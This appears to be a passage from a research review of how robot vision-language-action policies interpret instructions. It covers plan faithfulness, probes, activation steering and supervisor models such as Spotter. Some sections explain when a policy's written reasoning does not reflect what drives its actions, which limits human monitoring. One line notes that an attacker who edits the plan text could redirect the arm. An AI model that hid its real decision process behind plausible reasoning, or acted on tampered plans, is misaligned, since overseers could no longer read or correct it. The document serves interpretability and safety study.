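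Both arguments apply to people as much as to robots, so they can't show that robots in particular lack meanings. Anyone who accepts that a child knows what "extinct" means does so without a logical proof. But the evidence is stronger for the child, who can explain the word, correct a mistake and use it in conversation, whereas the basic version of RT-2 responds to a robot instruction only with numbers that control its arm.

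The two puzzles also differ in how much they matter to a robot's user. A gripper that lifts a rabbit also lifts its undetached parts, so the robot does the same thing under either interpretation. But exceptions like those in "quus" lead to different actions in scenes where they apply. Langosco and colleagues describe a similar distinction, taken from research on inferring rewards from behaviour. Some rewards differ only in ways that never affect which action is best, such as their scale. Others fit all the behaviour observed so far but differ in which actions are best in new situations, and this second kind of ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization.

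Real policies do have such exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects, π0.5's behaviour roughly fit the rule "reach for the named object unless it has moved more than 30 cm", which sounds as artificial as "quus". Researchers can find such exceptions by varying what stayed constant in training, such as positions, pairings and the task that goes with a scene.

If a policy's choices are orderly, varied tests can help predict what it will do in scenes they didn't cover. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on three quarters of the object pairs they had tested. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent whose choices included many arbitrary exceptions would have been less predictable. These agents were small networks in simple mazes, and a VLA's choices among toys may not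 follow an equally simple pattern.

Evidence from inside a network can narrow the candidates further, because policies that behave alike may work differently. One policy's errors with different objects can also look alike but have different causes. In π0.5, attention followed the butter to its new place even when the arm did not, but with the barbecue sauce, Zhang and colleagues found little sign that the model linked the name to the bottle at all.

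## Reading and changing the robot's interpretation of an instruction

The wording of an instruction doesn't show how a policy interprets it, because the arm's movements depend on the internal states that the words and the camera image produce. If a robot told to "pick up the extinct animal" reaches for the toy whale, a person can change the instruction to "pick up the dinosaur". But rewording may not help, since policies such as π0.5 often carry out a scene's usual task regardless of the instruction.

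Researchers have therefore looked for ways to read or change the robot's interpretation of an instruction. Some train the policy to write a plan before it acts, and others analyse the network's internal states. Other methods correct the robot's movements while it works, without reading the interpretation.

### Plans written before the action

The RT-2 variant that plans responds to "I'm hungry" with the line "Plan: pick rxbar chocolate", followed by the numbers for the arm. A person who reads the plan in time can stop the robot if the hungry guest is allergic to nuts. With z for the plan, the policy now has two steps:

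π(z, a | o, l) = π(z | o, l) · π(a | z, o, l)

The second factor still contains the image o and the instruction l, so the network could compute the action from those two without using the plan. The examples from Brohan and colleagues include sensible plans, such as choosing a rock as a hammer, but a plan can be sensible and match the action even if the network didn't use it.

Editing the plan is a better test of whether it affects the robot's actions. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a policy that writes a longer chain of reasoning before each action. On its three hardest tasks, including picking up an object that wasn't yellow, the policy succeeded 32% of the time. The researchers then let a person interrupt each episode once and comment on what was going wrong. ChatGPT rewrote the chain to fit the comment, and the policy acted on the corrected chain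 for five steps. Success rose to 80%, so the edits evidently affected the arm's movements. But the edits also gave the policy help from someone who could see its mistake, so the gain is a poor measure of how much the original chains had influenced its actions.

### Whether a different plan changes the action

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the plan from that of the instruction. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes a new plan, as a chain of reasoning, before every 10 actions. They swapped object names in the instruction, the plan, or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes per condition in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

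| Instruction | Plan | Success on the original task, compared with unedited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong objects | 20.8 points lower |
| Wrong objects | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

Inserting a correct plan recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction. The image and the instruction were the same in both cases, so the content of the plan must have influenced the arm. But the robot still did much worse than in unedited runs, and the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. The most likely reason is that the instruction also affects the actions without going through the plan. Part of the gap may come from the method, because inserting a plan can alter the action slightly even when it is the plan the model has just written.

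*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports different results for the same model. DeepThinkVLA succeeded 89.0% of the time with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with no reasoning. Reversing the part of the text about which action to take moved the gripper's approach by only 0.1 mm and changed the gripper command in 18.8% of action chunks, a smaller share than gibberish changed.

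Differences between tasks may explain the conflict. Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the plans in LIBERO's other suites and found that this hurt performance mainly in the Goal suite. When the scene makes the task obvious, a policy can succeed with almost any text in its plan. The effect also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model GraspVLA received a plan and an instruction that described different tasks. It did the plan's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

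These results also matter for safety, because if a supervisor can redirect the arm by editing the plan, an attacker with access to the same text can too.

### Whether the plan gives the real reason

A plan can improve a robot's performance without describing how the robot chose its action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Their strictest definition requires the action to follow the reasoning even when someone overwrites part of the text. If a self-driving car's reasoning ends in "lane keeping" and a researcher changes this to "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, and the original camera image should have no separate route through which it could keep the car in its lane.

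DeepThinkVLA doesn't appear to meet this standard. Its success rate was 38 points below normal when it had a correct plan but a wrong instruction, so something other than the plan was probably influencing the arm.

Overwriting text is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues train a critic to check whether five pairs are consistent, such as the image and the scene description, or the stated decision and the movement. A faithful policy would pass every check, but so could a policy that produces plausible text and computes its action separately. For example, "The dinosaur is extinct, so I will pick up the dinosaur" is consistent with grasping the toy dinosaur, even if the arm would have grasped it anyway because it is easy to hold.

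A comparison of 200 driving scenes showed signs of this separation, as reinforcement learning often improved a model's predicted path even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The evidence comes from cars, but robot arms have the same two-step structure.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures dependence on the text more directly. The researchers stop the reasoning after i steps, force the model to output an action, and compute its distance from the action that follows the full reasoning. A large distance means that the later steps affected the action. The distance was notably small even when the model had written no reasoning, so much of the action seems to have been settled before the first line. The paper suggests that this is because the model started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. Even a large distance would not show that the model used the meaning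 of the text, because gibberish can also change an action.

According to *Do What You Say* (2025), a policy trained by behaviour cloning may pursue a completely different subgoal from the one in its plan, because the training objective doesn't reward actions for matching the plan. The paper's remedy is to check at run time whether the outcomes of candidate movements would satisfy the plan. This can make the robot carry out its plan, but it doesn't correct a plan based on a misreading of the instruction.

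*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps a policy when the training text is reliable, relevant to the action and able to shape the network's internal states, and that longer or more explicit reasoning doesn't automatically help.

### Reading internal states with a probe

Researchers can also look for information in the internal states of a policy that writes nothing. A probe is a small function trained to predict some property from those states. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the simplest kind,

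f(x) = Wᵀx + b

where x is the average of one layer's internal states over all tokens. They run the model on recorded scenes for which they know the answer, such as the height of the gripper, choose W and b to minimise the error, and test the probe on scenes they held back.

Probes of OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 explained between 81% and 100% of the variation in gripper position. They predicted the robot's next movement much less accurately, particularly on recordings of real robots. The π0 models can receive the robot's joint measurements as input, so a probe that scores highly for position may only be reading that input back. Neither result shows how the policy interprets a word.

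Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the policy uses what it reads. Suppose that an internal state consists of two numbers, s for the scene and w for the object named in the instruction, and that the next layer computes the movement as

a = 3s + 0·w

A probe can recover w without error, but changing w never changes the movement.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes to tell which kind of prompt a model had received, such as a correct instruction, an empty one or a negated one. The probes were right more than 99% of the time for every VLA tested. When the researchers put "do not" in front of a task, π0.5 still completed it in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. The network contained information that distinguished negated prompts, but this made no visible difference to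 what the arm did. Jiang and colleagues got the same kind of result with the classifier they trained to identify the named object.

### Testing what an internal state does

To find out whether a policy uses some piece of information, researchers have to change the internal state and see what happens to the movement. In activation patching, they run the model once with the original instruction and once with an altered one, and save the internal states from both runs. They then repeat the altered run with the original state restored at a single layer ℓ. The effect of that layer is

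effect(ℓ) = M(altered run with layer ℓ restored) − M(altered run)

where M measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one. If restoring a layer brings the movement back towards the demonstration, that layer carries information from the instruction that the arm depends on.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applies this method, along with a faster approximation, to 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings. According to the approximation, reversing a direction such as "left" had a much larger effect than changing the name of an object, and naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. This finding is fairly solid for GR00T N1.7, where the approximation's correlation with the direct test was 0.95, but doubtful for π0.5, where it was only 0.09. Because the experiment compares every movement with the original demonstration, it can show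 that "left" influences the arm's movement, but not whether the arm moves left.

In a more drastic replacement, Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's internal states during one task and inserted them while the robot was given a different scene and instruction. π0.5 almost always repeated the recorded path, whereas states that represented something like "pick up the cup" should have made the arm reach for the cup in the new scene. In 50 trials on a physical arm, the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the object's old position every time.

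In the experiment, the researchers replaced the states in the last two of the expert's 18 layers, where the network has nearly finished computing the movement and would be expected to represent a path. Without the replacement, the same arm went to the displaced object. The experiment therefore doesn't show that π0.5 represents only coordinates.

The VLM is a more promising place to look for the goal. Grant and colleagues gave models no instruction but edited the VLM's internal states at the positions where the instruction would have been. The models again chose the right task in four of the five architectures, all except OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. Random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not have this effect.

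### Steering the robot from inside

If an internal state affects the arm, a person can in principle change that state to control the arm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents the first framework for doing this with VLAs. The method matches activity inside the network to words in the model's vocabulary, which revealed patterns related to speed and direction. Strengthening such a pattern changed how the robot moved, without retraining.

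Buurmeijer and colleagues use their probes for the same purpose. They choose a range for some property and, whenever the probe's estimate falls outside it, make the smallest change to the internal state that brings the estimate back. If the estimate is below the minimum m, the change is

u = (m − f(x)) · W / ‖W‖²

For example, if the state is x = (1, 0.5) and the probe has W = (3, 4) and b = 0, the estimate is 3 + 2 = 5. For a minimum of 10, the formula gives u = 5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8). Adding u to x gives the new state (1.6, 1.3), whose estimate is 4.8 + 5.2 = 10.

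The researchers ran four tests of this on π0.5, in which the robot had to choose how to grasp an object or which object to take. The wine bottle test was in simulation, and the other three used a physical arm.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | With a prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
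| Take a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

Steering worked far better than asking in words, which fits the finding by Park and colleagues that policies make poor use of advice about how to do a task. The robot took the safe object in all 50 trials of both object tests. This is strong evidence for these two scenes, but 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

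The mug result shows that putting the probe's estimate inside the desired range doesn't guarantee the desired behaviour. The change always does this, but the robot still grasped the rim in 26% of trials. The probe also has to be trained on labelled trials of that behaviour, and one that distinguishes a banana from a fork may have learned nothing about what is safe to put in a blender. A user who wanted the robot to avoid a ceramic knife would have to test again, and perhaps collect new trials.

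### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues propose as a remedy for vision shortcuts, needs no access to internal states. In the form of Bayes' rule that they use to explain the shortcut, one can give the instruction more weight by raising its factor, P(l | a, o), to a power ω:

π_ω(a | o, l) ∝ π(a | o) · P(l | a, o)^ω

By Bayes' rule, P(l | a, o) is proportional to π(a | o, l) / π(a | o). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives, up to a constant,

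log π_ω = log π(a | o) + ω · [log π(a | o, l) − log π(a | o)]

In the invented example of the bowl and the mug, the words favoured the mug by 20 to 1 but the scene favoured the bowl by 49 to 1, so the probability of reaching for the mug was 29%. Setting ω = 2 squares the odds from the words to 400 to 1, which raises that probability to 89%.

Fang and colleagues apply the same idea to the movements themselves. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without, and extend the difference between them:

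a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

The two formulas agree exactly if both policies are normal distributions with the same spread, because a is then the mean of the new distribution. The researchers acknowledge that the formula for movements is otherwise a rule of thumb.

Suppose the bowl is on the left and the mug is on the right. Without an instruction, the policy moves the gripper 9 mm to the left. With "pick up the mug", it moves the gripper 3 mm to the left, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 mm to the right.

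| ω | Calculation, with right as positive | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 + 0 · 6 | 9 mm left |
| 1 | −9 + 1 · 6 | 3 mm left, as in the unmodified policy |
| 1.5 | −9 + 1.5 · 6 | None |
| 2 | −9 + 2 · 6 | 3 mm right |
| 3 | −9 + 3 · 6 | 9 mm right |

At ω = 1.5, the gripper moves towards neither object. Blending two policies' movements can produce a movement that neither policy would choose, which is less likely when blending their probabilities.

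The researchers obtain the movement the robot would make without an instruction in two ways. The simpler way is to run the same VLA without the instruction. The other is to train a separate model that never receives language, which gives a cleaner estimate of how the scene alone influences the movement. The table shows the results on LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of new instructions for familiar scenes.

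| Model and guidance | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5, instruction left out | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5, separate model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0, none | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0, instruction left out | 31.9% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0, separate model | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |

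Guidance with a separate model improved π0.5 on every measure, but it was much better at preventing the old task than at getting the robot to complete the instructed one. π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 percentage points less often and the instructed task only 8.5 points more often. π0 completed the old task 19.2 points less often and the instructed task 0.8 points more often. So in many trials the robot completed neither task. On the physical arm, success rates rose more, by an average of 17.2 points.

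The formula amplifies whatever effect the instruction has, even when the policy has misinterpreted it. If a policy took "mug" to mean the bowl, the instruction might shift the movement from 9 mm left to 12 mm left, and ω = 2 would extend that to 15 mm left. If a policy treats an object's name as a label for a remembered place, the formula would push the movement further toward that place. The difference a_cond − a_uncond can still help a person monitoring the robot, because a value near zero indicates that the instruction is having almost no effect.

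### Giving the policy a target

Another system can work out which object the instruction refers to, as an alternative to strengthening the policy's own interpretation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called ReGuide in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*. They argue that when familiar elements appear in new combinations, policies usually fail at choosing the target, not at finishing the task. Once the gripper is in a familiar position beside the right object, the policy can often still handle it.

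ReGuide uses a separate grounding module, which identifies the named object and reports where everything is. It then estimates where the policy is heading by adding the planned movements to the current position,

q̂ = q + Σ ū(a)

where ū(a) is the distance the arm is likely to travel for command a. If the gripper is at 0 cm and has five planned movements of about 3 cm to the left, the predicted endpoint is 15 cm to the left. Suppose the bowl is there and the instruction names a mug on the right. ReGuide takes over, moves the gripper to a suitable position near the mug and returns control to the policy.

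The researchers tested this on LIBERO tasks with one element changed, such as the object or the destination. Without ReGuide, π0.5 succeeded in 94.0% of trials on the original tasks and 39.0% on the changed ones. ReGuide raised success on the changed tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and up to 75.0 on a physical arm. These are maximum gains, not averages, but they support the claim that the policy retains much of its skill even when it chooses the wrong object. Some of the benefit may come from the module's precise object positions, which the policy alone must infer from images.

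The predicted endpoint gives a person an estimate, before contact, of which object the arm is actually approaching. Neither the instruction nor a written plan provides this. The endpoint doesn't explain why the arm is going there. ReGuide replaces the policy's interpretation with the module's rather than correcting it, so if the module took "the extinct animal" to be the whale, ReGuide would pull the arm away from the dinosaur.

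### Making reworded instructions work alike

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for policies that can perform a task under one wording but fail under another. Yin and Zhang argue that such policies still recognise the task internally but lose that information before producing an action. The method has a similar name to parts of ReGuide but, unlike them, does not give the policy a target.

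In their best-known experiment, they used a small model called VLA-Adapter. Just before the last block of the action network, they replaced the internal state produced by a reworded instruction with the one produced by the original wording. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that the rest of the network works when it gets a familiar state. It is little evidence of what the reworded state contained, because the inserted state came from the familiar instruction and already contained the right answer.

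Another of their tests avoids this problem. They used some tasks to find 32 directions in which rewording an instruction typically shifts the internal state, then removed those directions from the state in other tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% over 20 episodes. The edit contained no information about the right task, so the state produced by the reworded instruction must already have contained it, at least in the episodes that improved.

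The remedy is to encode the instruction with a frozen text network, T5, which doesn't receive the image, and to train a new action expert on that encoding. On 4,092 episodes with reworded instructions, success rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. For π0.5, which already handled rewording well, it rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%. All the episodes involve the same ten tasks in one scene, so a policy could do well by matching each instruction to one of them. The method makes the policy more consistent but doesn't make its interpretation easier to read.

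### Having a separate model watch the robot

A supervisor can also wait for the robot to make a mistake. In *Spotter*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tested whether policies could correct themselves. They stopped the robot after a failed grasp, had a VLM describe the problem, and used its answer as the new instruction. Even with three attempts, the policies recovered from fewer than one failure in ten.

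Spotter therefore lets the VLM do the repair. While the policy runs, a small, fast VLM checks each chunk of movement for signs of trouble. After two suspicious checks in a row, or immediately if the gripper seems empty, a larger VLM examines the images, the robot's measurements and the history of the episode. If it confirms an error, it writes a short diagnosis and a plan of simple movements, such as "lift" or "move to point". It also describes what the cameras should show afterwards, so that a later check can show whether the repair worked.

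With this supervision, π0.5's success rate rose from 53% to 83% on a physical robot and from 47.2% to 57.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, a difficult simulated benchmark. Much of this improvement probably has little to do with interpretation, because many of the errors are missed grasps. Spotter can also catch a robot reaching for the wrong object, but the overall success rates don't show how often it did.

The diagnosis is easy to read, but it describes how the VLM interpreted the scene and the instruction, which may differ from how the policy interpreted them. If both models misinterpret what the speaker wants, the supervisor won't detect the error. Spotter also acts only after an error has begun. The arm can still go back for a lime left in a pan, but correction comes too late once a cup of coffee has tipped over.

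### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a person can read | What it can change | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The intended object or step | The action, if it depends on the plan | Whether the plan describes the real cause |
| Probe | One chosen property of the internal state | Nothing | Whether the policy uses that property |
| Activation steering | The probe's estimate | A grasp or choice of object covered by labelled trials | Whether the edit works in other scenes |
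| Counterfactual action guidance | How far the instruction shifts the movement | The size of the shift | Whether the shift is towards the right object |
| ReGuide | The object the arm is approaching | The object it approaches | Why the policy chose another object |
| Grounded Semantic Re-binding | Nothing new | How consistently the policy handles rewording | What it takes the instruction to mean |
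| Spotter | The VLM's diagnosis and expected result | The movement after an error | How the policy interpreted the instruction |

A tester could use some of these methods to check each other. Suppose a policy responds to "pick up the extinct animal" by writing "pick up the dinosaur", and its predicted endpoint is at the dinosaur. The tester could change "dinosaur" to "whale" in the plan without changing the instruction or the scene. If the endpoint moved to the whale, the plan would be helping to choose the target. Repeating the test with the toys rearranged would rule out the possibility that the policy was moving to a remembered location. To find out why the policy wrote "dinosaur", the tester would still need other scenes, such as the one with the mammoth.
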